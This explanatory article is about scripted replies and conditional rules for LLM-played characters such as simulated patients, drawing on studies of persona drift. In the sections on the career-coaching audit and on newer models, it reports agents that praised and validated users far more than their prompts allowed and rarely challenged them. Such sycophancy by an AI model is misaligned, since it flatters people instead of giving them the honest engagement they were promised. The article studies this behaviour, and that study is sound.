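# Scripted answers and conditional rules for language-model characters: keeping a character consistent without making it repetitive

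## What are predefined answer conditions?

A predefined answer condition is a rule that pairs a situation in a conversation with a reply, or a kind of reply, prepared in advance. An example is "If the customer asks about refunds, say that they take ten days." Designers write these rules for characters played by a computer program, such as simulated patients for medical students, simulated children and pupils, coaching agents, voice assistants, and role-play chatbots. The rules make a character dependable because its designer knows roughly how it will answer an expected question. But they can also make the character answer a follow-up question by repeating the sentence it has just used.

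Most such characters now run on a large language model, and what a rule can do depends on how such a model writes.

### How a language model writes a reply

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token from the text before it. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. For Claude, Anthropic's assistant, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model writes a reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

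At each of these steps, the model takes the context as input, which consists of the designer's instructions, the conversation so far, and the part of the reply already written. The model's general knowledge of language and the world comes from training, but a particular character, with a name and a history, usually exists only as text in the context.

The picking involves chance, and a setting, the temperature, controls how much. Suppose a patient's reply has got as far as "The pain feels", and the model gives "tight" a probability of 0.6, "heavy" 0.3 and "sharp" 0.1. Those are the odds at temperature 1. At any other temperature T, the program raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

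q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "tight" rises to about 0.78 and that of "sharp" falls to 0.02. At 2, the three words' probabilities are closer together, at roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The University of Virginia's Research Computing service describes settings of 0.1 to 0.3 as focused and 0.8 to 1.0 as more varied. Near zero, the model should choose the most likely token every time, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at 0.

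A low temperature doesn't guarantee a fixed reply, and on some recent models designers can't change the setting at all. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a programmer who requested a temperature of 0.1 got an error message that the model accepted only the default value of 1. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists the sampling settings as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. Designers using these models have to control replies mostly through the wording of their instructions.

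Those words go into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's messages and that the user normally doesn't see. The system prompt stays in the context throughout the conversation, so it affects every reply. For a character, it contains the persona, which describes who the character is, what has happened to them, how they talk and what they know.

### Mrs Hale

Mrs Hale is an invented patient, and a medical student has to find out what is wrong with her. Her designer has written this system prompt:

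> You are Mrs Hale, 62, a retired school secretary. You are polite and a little frightened. You have come in with chest pain that began this morning while you were carrying shopping upstairs. You smoke ten cigarettes a day.
>
> 1. If the student asks about the pain, say exactly: "It's like a tight band round my chest, doctor."
> 2. If the student asks whether you smoke, deny it. If the student asks again, admit it.
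> 3. If the student asks about anything outside your case, say: "I don't know, doctor."

The opening paragraph is her persona. The numbered lines are predefined answer conditions of different kinds. The line about the tight band is a scripted reply, which she must give word for word. "I don't know, doctor" is a fallback reply for when nothing else fits. The smoking rule specifies what she admits and when, but not the wording.

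The field has no standard name for predefined answer conditions. Anthropic's *Increase output consistency*, a page of advice for developers, uses "expected responses". OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) and xAI's *Speech to Speech API* both use "sample phrases", and the OpenAI guide warns that the model may overuse them. Programmers use the term "canned replies". Medical educators use "scripts", which they had long before language models.

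Standardized patients are people who learn the part of a patient so that every student or doctor meets the same case. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a test of Chinese online doctors, the researchers tried to script an answer to every question a physician might ask. Their actors also learned how to insist on a diagnosis or a prescription if the doctor gave none, which is in effect a conditional rule. Such scripts carry over fairly directly to language models. In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used one set of scripts for four human actors and a DeepSeek language model. The actors rehearsed until they could play their roles consistently. For the model, the team fixed the patient's background, emotional tone and permitted disclosures in advance, then adjusted the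 instructions by hand until at least four of seven experts voted each simulated patient "qualified".

### From a fixed line to a trait

Rules vary widely in how much of the answer they fix. The strictest give the character a line to say word for word. For example, Anthropic's older guide *Keep Claude in character* requires a career coach named Joe to say "Sorry, I didn't understand that. Could you rephrase your question?" when he is unsure how to respond.

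A slightly looser rule gives the character several lines to choose from. The simulated patient in *MedEasy* (2026) answers questions outside its case with phrases like "No," "It's normal," or "I didn't really notice." The choice matters because a doctor can cross a symptom off after hearing "No" but not after hearing "I didn't really notice."

In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) used a simulated patient to test AI doctors. Their prompt template instructs the model playing the patient to select the most appropriate reply from a prepared set. If nothing in the set covers the question, the patient gives a suitable negative or an "I don't know". If the doctor repeats a question, the patient rewords the earlier answer and mentions having given it already. The template sounds strict, but the body of the article says the patient was free to paraphrase. It is often unclear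 from the prompt alone whether the model must follow a prepared line exactly or can treat it as a suggestion.

Some designers make it clear that a line is only a suggestion. In *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a system for teaching groups of medical students, the simulated patient must steer irrelevant questions back to the illness. The prompt illustrates this with an anxious patient who, asked about work, might answer "My job? Who can think about that now!" This sample phrase shows the tone, and the model can write its own version.

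A still looser condition gives the character a fact but no wording. In *ClinDEF* (2025), the patient prompt includes a disease description that the model must not copy verbatim; it has to express the symptoms in everyday language. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) also requires plain speech but strictly limits the content. The patient knows only what its profile says about it, and must deny or fail to recall anything else. Mrs Hale's shopping bags are an example of this kind of condition, since she has to get the stairs and the morning right but can phrase them however she likes.

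Other rules govern behaviour. When the doctor asks broadly about other medical conditions, the *ProbMedTOD* patient names one or two of the most significant and leaves the doctor to ask about the rest. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) uses much more elaborate rules. Its patient has a trust level that rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when the clinician is neutral and falls when the clinician is dismissive. The patient can reveal a hidden fact only when trust has reached that fact's threshold and a specific opening condition is also met. Mrs Hale's smoking rule is a simpler version of this that uses a count of two instead of a trust level.

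The loosest instructions give a trait, such as "polite and a little frightened", without a condition. The persona template in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) is almost entirely of this kind. It has slots for the role and its description, followed by instructions to speak from the character's perspective, engage with the user's questions, stay in character and offer insights that only such a person would have. The closest thing to a condition is an instruction to respond in character if the user confronts the model about being an AI.

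Most working prompts mix several of these. The prompt in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), written for a seven-minute practical exam, has the patient open with a set phrase, admit ignorance when the case doesn't contain the answer, and otherwise reply in a sentence or two of everyday speech. It also forbids the patient to "repeat the same closing line over and over", presumably because this had happened.

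### AcmeBot

Many developers will have started from something like Anthropic's own example, AcmeBot, an invented assistant for an invented technology company called AcmeTechCo. Its prompt sets out a role (analyse technical documents, give insights, keep a professional and concise tone), some general rules, and three situations with an answer for each. If a user asks about the company's intellectual property, AcmeBot is to answer, "I cannot disclose TechCo's proprietary information." If the question is about best practices, the answer begins "Per ISO/IEC 25010, we prioritize...", citing an international standard for software quality. If a document is unclear, the answer begins "To ensure accuracy, please clarify section 3.2..."

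All three are in quotation marks, but they are different kinds of rules. The model could use the refusal word for word. The sentence about best practices is unfinished, so the model has to supply the content. The request to clarify section 3.2 makes sense only if the user's document has a section 3.2 and the problem is there, so it can only be a sample phrase. Anthropic introduces the set as "guidelines", which fits the last two better than the first.

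Along with the example, Anthropic advises the reader to "provide a list of common scenarios and expected responses", which it says "trains" Claude to handle diverse situations without breaking character. The quotation marks around "trains" are Anthropic's, and they are apt because the list only adds text to the context and doesn't change the model.

In October 2025, Anthropic's advice on characters paired the list of scenarios with prefilling, in which the developer writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. AcmeBot's replies, for example, began with the tag "[AcmeBot]" as a reminder of the role. By late November 2026, Anthropic had removed prefilling from the section on characters but kept the list of scenarios. It removed prefilling because models from Claude 4.6 on reject requests that prefill the latest reply, according to *Prompting best practices*,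 Anthropic's guide to its current models. The guide still recommends giving the model a role, even in a single sentence, and ranks examples among the most reliable ways to steer tone and format. It also recommends varying the examples enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns, but AcmeBot's one line per situation gives the model little variety.

The advice still holds, but Anthropic offers no measurements with it, so developers have to test for themselves how well such a list keeps a character consistent.

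### Three decisions in every reply

An actor or a program answering a question has to recognise the situation, choose what information to give, and choose the words. A model working from a single system prompt may do all three together as it writes each token. Separating these steps is still useful because it shows which of them each form of rule takes away from the model.

| Form of rule | Mrs Hale's version | Who recognises the situation | Who chooses the content | Who chooses the words |
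|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | The tight band, word for word | Model | Designer | Designer |
| Alternative lines | Three ways to say she doesn't know | Model | Designer, if the lines mean the same | Model, from the designer's list |
| Sample phrase | "Say something like: it's a tight band" | Model | Designer | Model, close to the designer's line |
| Fact in free words | Began this morning, carrying shopping | Model | Designer | Model |
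| Rule about behaviour | Denies smoking until asked again | Model, which must also keep count | Designer, for each stage | Model |
| Trait | Polite, a little frightened | No set situation | Model | Model, in the given manner |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the designer gives up control of the wording first and the content later. As long as the rule is only a sentence in a prompt, the model always has to recognize when it applies. Suppose the student asks Mrs Hale, "When did it start?" The question is about the pain, so the "tight band" answer fits, but it is also about this morning and the shopping, and her prompt doesn't specify which answer takes priority.

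Some systems recognize the question in a separate step, outside the prompt of the model that writes the reply. In *DIPSY* (2026), a simulated psychiatric patient answers in two stages. The system first matches the interviewer's question to an item in the patient's hidden profile, or to none. A response generator then receives only that item from the profile, along with a description of how it shows in this patient, and writes a reply that fits the conversation. If nothing matches, the patient expresses uncertainty or says the symptom is absent. Other systems go further and match each message to an intent, a category such as "asks about smoking", that has a stored answer.

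The arrangement matters most for secrets. The response generator in *DIPSY* can't reveal a profile item that it never received. Similarly, the model that writes replies for the psychiatric patient with the trust level sees a hidden fact only after the controls release it. Kozlova and colleagues instead put the full list of answers into the patient's prompt and told the model not to volunteer any symptoms. Mrs Hale works the same way. The model has the fact that she smokes ten cigarettes a day in its context before the student types anything, and only an instruction stops it from revealing this.

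A recognition mistake also does more harm under a strict rule. Suppose the model mistakes "When did it start?" for a general question about the pain. If Mrs Hale had only a fact to convey, that the pain is tight and goes all the way round, the model could still adapt its wording to the question and mention that the pain started in the morning. With a fixed line, the model can't do this, so the student who asked for a time gets a description of the pain instead.

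## Why do prepared answers keep a character consistent?

Designers accept that risk because a model that chooses all its own words may gradually stop playing the character, which researchers call drift. *Persistent Personas?* tested models playing a role for more than 100 rounds, each a user's message and a reply. One role was Lestat de Lioncourt, a vampire. At the start, Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about hurting people in Lestat's voice, with some relish. After a 102-round interview with Lestat, it answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

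Prepared answers should prevent drift, at least for the questions they cover. The evidence is indirect, because the main experiments on drift either used no script or scripted the user instead of the character.

### How a character fades

*Persistent Personas?* tested eight fictional characters on seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each character went through two kinds of conversation. In one, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, hobbies and values. In the other, the user made ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers then cut each conversation off at ten points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the model the same test questions at each point, so any change in the answers had to come from the conversation before them.

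A judge model scored the characters' replies for knowledge, style and whether they avoided mentioning being an AI. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and fell further when the user made ordinary requests. Larger models' scores fell less, but no model was large enough to prevent the drop. The persona was in the system prompt the whole time, and no conversation came close to filling the model's context.

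As the characters faded, the models' answers to personality questions moved away from the character's profile and towards those of the same model with no persona. The researchers also looked for wording patterns that distinguished the character from the model with no persona, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. By the last round, they found 41% fewer of these patterns.

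At first, the characters followed general instructions less well than the plain models did. This gap closed during the interviews, but only because the characters were reverting to the plain models' behavior. With ordinary requests, quality rose and then fell in the later rounds for both characters and plain models. These scores are not very reliable, since a human rater agreed with the judge on only 58% of a sample. A second test, scored by a program, set exact constraints such as using four different conjunctions. The characters did worse than the plain models on this test too, but most changes over the conversation were not statistically significant.

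Newer models also drift, and in far fewer than 100 rounds. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) who tells a friend about the school day. Judge models scored how strongly the symptoms showed, from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first four messages to 7.6 in the last four. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 of them the student's, so a character can fade in a conversation no longer than a medical interview.

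One likely cause is dilution. To compute the next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, known as attention, and the weights add up to one. As the conversation grows, that total is divided among more tokens, so the persona's share may shrink. Mrs Hale's prompt is about 140 tokens long, which would be about 0.2% of the context after 64,000 tokens, the length of the longest conversation with the smaller Gemma model. Dilution remains a hypothesis, because a model can still give a few important tokens a lot of weight. It also seems unlikely to explain everything, as 28 messages aren't much text.

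The model's training probably matters too. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to act as a helpful assistant, and it tends to return to that role. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a software fault that showed this. Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, had begun to talk about Paul as somebody else. The software supplied Paul's persona at the start of a session and then left it out of the system prompt, although the conversation was still in the context. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, compared with none of 20 when the persona was in the system prompt on every turn. Some of the faulty agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. But when Fraile Navarro then asked "who am I talking to right now?", 17 of 18 such agents answered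 as Claude.

Training also rewards agreeable, socially desirable replies. Leins and colleagues suggest that this draws models away from characters who behave in less acceptable ways, such as a student who interrupts people and forgets deadlines.

Models can also drift away from the assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual assistant persona in different conversations. Coding and writing kept it close, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved it well away. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and found that long coding sessions could also weaken the assistant persona, substantially in some models. The subject and length of a conversation can apparently move a model away from whatever role it started in.

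### Scripted questions, free answers

In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) appear to show that a script stops drift. They ran 3,952 conversations of nine exchanges each, with five models playing students or office workers, most of them with some degree of ADHD. In half of the conversations, another model played a friend who listened and made up follow-up questions. The other half were "scripted". Judge models rated how visible the ADHD traits were on a scale from 0 to 36. For students with strong traits, the score fell by 4.0 points in the unscripted conversations and by only 0.1 in the scripted ones.

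The script contained only the questions, and the model wrote all of the student's replies freely. Three questions introduced a situation (a lecture, group work and homework), and each was followed by the same two questions, "Can you help me understand that better?" and "What do you mean by ..." The result is therefore evidence about the structure of the conversation, not about prepared answers.

The students in the free conversations may not have lost their persona. Every three exchanges, the researchers had the model fill in an ADHD questionnaire as the student, and its answers hardly changed. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that a free conversation may move away from situations where ADHD shows, while fixed questions can "mechanically re-elicit" the traits.

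Staying on the subject doesn't seem to be enough, though. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, the friend had instructions to keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework, and the symptoms still faded. The fixed questions were more pointed. One asked the student to imagine a teacher explaining something for 20 to 30 minutes and to describe their "inner experience", which almost prompts the student to describe a wandering mind.

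Dollis, Brito and colleagues (2025), in *When Avatars Have Personality*, also scripted the questioner. They simulated 500 consultations in which the doctor's six lines were fixed, partly to stop the conversation from wandering, and a model wrote the patient's 3,000 replies. The software also gave the model the patient's personality again at every turn. A judge model rated 87.5% of the replies as fitting the patient's disease. The figure was 95% for depression but only 77.8% for headache and for dengue.

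Results for personality were much less even. The judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 against the patient's assigned personality and against a randomly chosen wrong one. Extroverted, anxious patients scored 4.65 for the right personality and 2.21 for a wrong one. Introverted, distrustful patients scored higher for a wrong personality (3.18) than for their own (1.92). Six turns leave little time for drift, so these patients may not have shown their assigned personality from the start. Dollis and colleagues suspect that terse replies leave too little room to convey distrust. A few prepared lines might help such patients, but the study didn't give patients any. It also had no unscripted doctor for comparison, so the effect of the doctor's script is unknown.

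### Mr Wunderlich

An older study, *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient* (Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues, 2024), did give the character prepared answers. It used GPT-3.5 to play Ferdinand Wunderlich, a 48-year-old with nausea, weight loss and chronic fatigue. The prompt described his case and listed the topics a student should ask about, each with some information or a possible answer. Twenty-eight students interviewed him, producing 826 question-answer pairs.

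The team had trouble keeping the model in role, especially when the conversation turned to serious illness. Adding detail about the role, stressing that the model should impersonate a patient, and telling it not to assist the user all had little effect. Ending every student message with the patient's name and a colon, as in the script of a play, helped most, because the most likely continuation was then a line spoken by Mr Wunderlich. The team also tried special markers to show where the dialogue began, but the model copied them into its replies and sometimes announced the end of the dialogue. A plain explanation of what the list contained worked better.

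When the script explicitly covered a question, 94.4% of the answers drew directly on it. When it didn't cover the question at all, the model made something up 56.4% of the time. Most inventions were harmless, for example that Mr Wunderlich hadn't travelled recently because of the pandemic.

Only 16 of 860 answers were medically implausible, but several of them sounded like an AI assistant. Seven were socially desirable rather than true to the case. For example, Mr Wunderlich, who had been overweight for years, claimed to eat a fairly balanced diet. In two others he tried to help the doctor, once by asking "How can I help you?" When a student asked what a physical examination would show, he apologised for being a language AI.

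Some of this is now out of date. The trick with the name is closely related to prefilling, which recent Claude models reject, and a persona in the system prompt can now achieve much of the same effect. Such a persona was enough to keep Paul answering as Paul in Fraile Navarro's tests. The gradual fading that Leins and colleagues measured is harder to fix.

Later models also seem to benefit from detailed case material. Chan, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered AI-Assisted Simulated Patient for Nursing Education*, tested two versions of a Cantonese-speaking patient on the same GPT-4o model. The share of replies that were inconsistent with the patient's script fell from 62.4% in the first version to 16.8% in the second. For the second version, the team added case information to the prompt, two or three sample dialogues per case and firmer limits on the role. It also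 lowered the temperature and changed how the software handled the conversation history, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the prepared material.

Mr Wunderlich's designers have since moved to GPT-4 and to simulating patients with depression. In *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) gave these simulated patients example answers and set the temperature to 0.1. The patients stayed in role in 93.2% of 778 answers. This result can't be compared with the 2024 figures because the team used different criteria and deliberately picked conversations in which students had got the diagnosis wrong. The team also found the answers "slightly repetitive", though usually natural enough.

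### Fewer chances to slip

Mr Wunderlich's mistakes suggest why prepared answers should work. A model writing freely has to choose the content and words of every reply, and any of these choices can make it respond as an assistant rather than as the character. This is probably most likely when the right answer for the character is unflattering, unhelpful or missing from the prompt. A prepared answer removes the choice in those cases. Mrs Hale's designer, for instance, can guess that a model might admit to the cigarettes too readily, and write a rule for that question.

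The 2024 study offers some support. Mr Wunderlich gave 2 implausible answers among the 578 he took directly from his script, and 11 among the 140 he invented. The comparison is imperfect because the questions the script didn't cover may have been harder or stranger. The model could also reword the possible answers on its list, so the results support supplying the content but provide little evidence about whether fixing the exact wording helps further.

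Even when mistakes are rare, many interviews can contain one. If Mr Wunderlich's 16 implausible answers had been distributed at random, about 40% of interviews with 27 questions would have contained at least one. A designer who can predict where mistakes will happen can prevent many of them with a few rules.

Leins and colleagues provide a different kind of support. They tried several ways of correcting their ADHD students during the conversation:

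| What the model received before some of its replies | How much more slowly the symptoms faded |
|---|---|
| A general reminder to keep to the persona | 22–27% |
| The full persona again | 35–38% |
| A new instruction for the current situation | 87% |

For the last of these, a second model read the latest messages, checked which symptoms had become too weak or too strong, and wrote two to four sentences on what to do next. A predefined answer condition similarly specifies how the persona applies in a particular situation, so the model doesn't have to work it out from a general description. But the second model's instructions came just before the reply, whereas a rule in the system prompt gets further from the reply as the conversation grows. The second model also used the same list of symptoms as the judges, which may have inflated the scores.

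Prepared answers may also help later replies stay in character. Once Mrs Hale has mentioned the tight band, the line becomes part of the context, and the model has an example of her voice to continue from. Fraile Navarro found that after the agent playing Paul had talked with a person in a conversation rich in Paul's character, it kept its identity in all 20 sessions, even though the persona was no longer in the system prompt. In *ContextEcho*, a single inserted exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual manner. Neither experiment used prepared answers, so applying their results to Mrs Hale is a guess.

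None of these studies compared the same character with and without prepared answers while keeping everything else the same, so the case for prepared answers rests mainly on evidence of how models go wrong when they write freely.

### When the model misses the cue

A prepared answer can only help if the model recognises the situation it was written for. Suppose that a model writing freely gets a certain question wrong with probability s, and that it recognises the matching rule with probability r. If the prepared answer is always right, the chance of a mistake falls from s to

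(1 − r) × s

When s is 20%, the model makes a mistake in 20% of the cases where it doesn't recognise the question. A model that recognises the question 95% of the time therefore makes a mistake in 1% of all cases, and one that recognises it only half the time makes a mistake in 10%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because an oddly worded question is likely to make the model both miss the rule and become more prone to mistakes without it.

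Suppose the student asks Mrs Hale, "Do you get through a packet a day?" Her rule covers questions about whether she smokes, but this question assumes that she does. If the model doesn't apply the rule, it may draw on the ten cigarettes in her persona and answer, "Only half a packet, doctor." That answer fits her biography but ruins the exercise, because the student was supposed to notice a denial and ask again.

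Some rules are even harder to recognise. *Deep Persona* (2026), a method for building characters with the help of experts, gives the example "If asked about your past, deflect unless trust is established." The model has to identify the question and judge whether trust has been established. The method also specifies the character's inner world in detail, on the grounds that instructions about behaviour can't reliably keep a role consistent over a long time. If the model misses a rule, it can at least improvise from that description.

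The other safeguard is a fallback reply, but a model may use it even when the script contains the answer. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, investigators asked 547 questions of a model working from a screenplay about patients awaiting surgery. It answered 543 appropriately, although the investigators had written the material and may have asked more predictable questions than a student would. In all four failures, one of them on a question about electrocardiogram results, the model replied that the information wasn't available when the screenplay contained it.

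Failures like these are hard to notice because the character stays in role. If the student asks Mrs Hale "What's it like?" and the model treats the question as outside her case, she will say, "I don't know, doctor," as a frightened patient might well do. The student will write down that she can't describe the pain, and miss the tight, band-like pain that should have pointed to her heart.

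## Which instructions does a model follow through a whole conversation?

A designer can find that kind of mistake by searching the transcripts for "I don't know, doctor" and reading the question before it. The instruction that Mrs Hale is "a little frightened" is much harder to check. If she stops sounding frightened after the fifth question, no search will show it, so somebody has to read her replies and judge.

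Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, studied an agent that helped young adults think about their careers. They labelled all 17,930 messages in its conversations and compared its behaviour with its system prompt. The agent mostly kept to the limit on reply length but almost never followed the instruction to challenge people gently.

### One model, two prompts

The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and was part of a randomised trial. Over four days, participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy against it, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. Some did this by talking with the agent, while others answered nearly the same questions in a survey. The researchers ran the trial twice in 2025, first with students and then with a larger sample from across the United States. In all, 185 people talked to the agent.

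The first prompt set predefined answer conditions, which required the agent to sort every message into a type, such as short, off topic or a sign of crisis, and respond as prescribed for that type. The students found the agent repetitive, so the team rewrote the prompt. The new prompt made the agent a "conversation partner" that should be natural and "avoid seeming scripted", but kept fixed wording for crises and for requests to stop early.

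| | First prompt | What the agent did | Second prompt | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | Keep them concise | 24% had at most two sentences | One or two sentences | 72% had at most two sentences |
| Number of questions | One at a time | 39% of replies asked for several answers | No limit | 42% of replies asked for several answers |
| Praise and reassurance | Only when necessary or appropriate | In 84% of replies | Don't be overly agreeable | In 52% of replies |
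| Challenge | No rule | In 1.1% of replies | Ask gently challenging questions | In 1.2% of replies |
| Restating what the user said | Connect the key insights | In 89% of replies | Summarise occasionally | In 84% of replies |
| Advice | Offer suggestions | In 20% of replies | No rule | In 8% of replies |
| Length of session | At least 15 answers from the user | 7% of sessions reached 15 | No minimum | No target to meet |
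| Ending | The agent sums up | Scripted ending in 97% of sessions | The user sums up | Scripted ending in 98% of sessions |

The agent also used the prepared wording in the handful of cases where somebody mentioned a crisis or asked to stop.

Nepal and colleagues don't report whether the new prompt reduced complaints of repetition. At least one participant in the second study still wrote that the bot "sometimes would just rephrase their questions rather than asking new things". Its replies were alike in structure. In 30% of them it restated what the person had said, praised it and asked an open question, and in another 27% it did the same without the praise. It restated and asked open questions about as often under the first prompt, so much of the sameness may have come from the model's default behavior rather than the tight script.

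### Countable rules and rules about manner

Nepal and colleagues distinguish rules anyone can check by counting, such as two sentences per reply, from rules about manner, such as not being overly agreeable. They conclude that the agent followed only countable rules.

The failures of manner were large. About 40% of the praise consisted of brief openers such as "Great", but even without those the agent praised people in roughly a third of its replies. It gave praise about half the time whether people were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and this rose to 67% only when they committed to something. In the second study, the agent didn't challenge 55% of the participants even once in four days.

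The agent still broke some countable rules. It ignored the instruction to ask one question at a time, and hardly any sessions reached the required fifteen answers. That requirement makes the model keep count across the conversation, as Mrs Hale's smoking rule does on a smaller scale. Even compliance with the two-sentence limit fell, from 82% of replies early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

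Another possible explanation for the pattern is that a model follows the rules that fit its usual behavior. The rules about manner that the audit measured all went against GPT-4o's tendency to praise, restate and agree. The second prompt also asked for a friendly and approachable tone, which the audit didn't measure and GPT-4o probably followed easily. The two-sentence limit counts against this explanation, because GPT-4o followed it after averaging 3.8 sentences under the vaguer first prompt. Both explanations may be partly right, and under either one, "polite" should be easy for Mrs Hale, but a distrustful or rude patient would be harder because that manner is both difficult to check and unlike the model's usual one.

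The comparison between the two prompts is only descriptive, because the participants changed along with the prompt. The students were about 21 on average and the second group about 25. Praise fell from 84% to 52% of replies, which could mean that the firmer wording worked or that the second group said less that invited praise. Randomly assigning the prompts within one group would have helped separate these explanations. The 1.2% figure for challenge is less ambiguous, because it is very low for an agent instructed to challenge, whatever the second group was like.

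### How reliable are the labels?

Two people first labelled the same 100 agent messages and 100 participant messages independently. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ten of the twelve labels had a kappa of at least 0.65, including praise at 0.72.

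Agreement on challenge, the category behind the most striking result, was only 0.34. The published figures imply that the two coders agreed on 93 of the 100 messages, but because both rarely saw a challenge, they would have agreed on about 89 by chance. The score is low because it counts only agreement beyond chance. The coders disagreed about which messages were challenges, but both found that challenges were rare.

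Language models then labelled the whole collection. The researchers tested four models on messages where the human coders had agreed, and used a GPT-5.6 model for ten of the labels. For the "challenge" label, three of the four models did poorly, with kappas between 0.20 and 0.39, so the team used Claude Sonnet 5, which reached 0.85. The 1.2% figure therefore depends on a single model's judgement, though only a very large error would change the conclusion.

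### Asking again

One rule the agent did follow may have done harm. Each day's activity required the participant to settle on something, such as one goal or one strategy, and the agent asked for a decision. In 175 of the 1,145 answers to these requests in the second study, people didn't decide, but said they didn't know or wanted a combination of the options. The agent almost always asked again.

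Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but the commitments were weakly worded, averaging 3.82 on a five-point scale of certainty, about half a point below the others. One exchange in nine ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration instead. The survey form, by contrast, had presented each question once and accepted any answer.

In the trial, people who talked to the agent ended up slightly more doubtful about their careers than people who filled in the form. Within the agent group, those who received more requests for a decision reported more doubt afterwards, even after accounting for their initial doubt. Nepal and colleagues tested 32 associations between the agent's or participants' behaviour and the final outcomes, and only this one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The amount of praise had no detectable effect.

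The evidence is still weak because it is a correlation among 107 people. Indecisive people attract more requests and might have ended up doubtful anyway. The number of repeated requests on its own had no statistically significant link with doubt, so the evidence against repetition itself comes mainly from those half-hearted commitments.

Nepal and colleagues recommend asking for a decision once and accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer. More generally, a rule needs to cover what happens when the conversation returns to the same point. Mrs Hale's smoking rule does this by giving her something different to do when the student asks again, but her rule about the pain doesn't.

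### Making manner visible

A designer who reads only a few transcripts may not notice when a character loses its manner, because no error message appears. A rule that calls for a specific question is easier to check. Mrs Hale's designer could replace "a little frightened" with "When the student mentions a test, ask whether it's serious." A search of the transcripts would then show how often she asked, so the designer would know whether the rule worked. However, the rule covers only one moment, and she may ask the same thing about every test.

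Nepal and colleagues suggest a similar rule for the career agent, allowing at most one affirming clause per reply and none in a reply that asks for a decision. They doubt that any wording would have made GPT-4o challenge people, and propose adding a second model whose only job is to raise one counterpoint per session. They haven't tested either idea.

Benchmarks offer designers little help with a character's manner, because they mostly test rules that are easy to score. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) collected instructions from real conversations but removed ones like "Write a creative response", on which judges disagree. Models still followed the remaining rules less accurately as conversations went on. Over 50 turns, the average accuracy of eleven models fell by 26% with a single rule and by 38% with three rules given at the start. When the user added the rules one at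 a time, it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule.

Under default settings, newer models still tend to reassure people. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.3, validated users in 74% to 96% of replies. But instructions about manner can now have a clear effect. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a system prompt that told them to put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic, but they also failed more often to give warmth where it was due. So the audit's bleak result for GPT-4o may not hold for current models, but a designer who changes one trait by instruction has to check related traits too.

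### Conditional rules on newer models

Predefined answer conditions are harder for a model to follow than a standing rule such as "keep it short", because the model has to apply them only at the right moment. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, compared several kinds of rule on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each conversation, the user stated one rule, moved on to related topics, and then, between the third and twelfth turns, made a request that the rule applied to.

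Models did worst on conditional rules, with 83.5% of replies correct, against 95.2% for rules about a persona and 95.4% for remembered facts. The article also gives a second set of averages that doesn't match the first. In that set, conditional rules are still last, at 88.6%, but persona rules are next to last, at 89.7%. The first set seems to contradict the audit, in which manner did badly, but because the two sets disagree, the results are weak evidence of how well models keep a persona. Most of the persona failures followed an emotional message from the user. This is a concern for simulated patients, which medical students use to practise such conversations.

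In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule when asked, even though it had failed to apply it. A designer therefore can't test whether the model will follow its instructions for Mrs Hale by asking it to state them.

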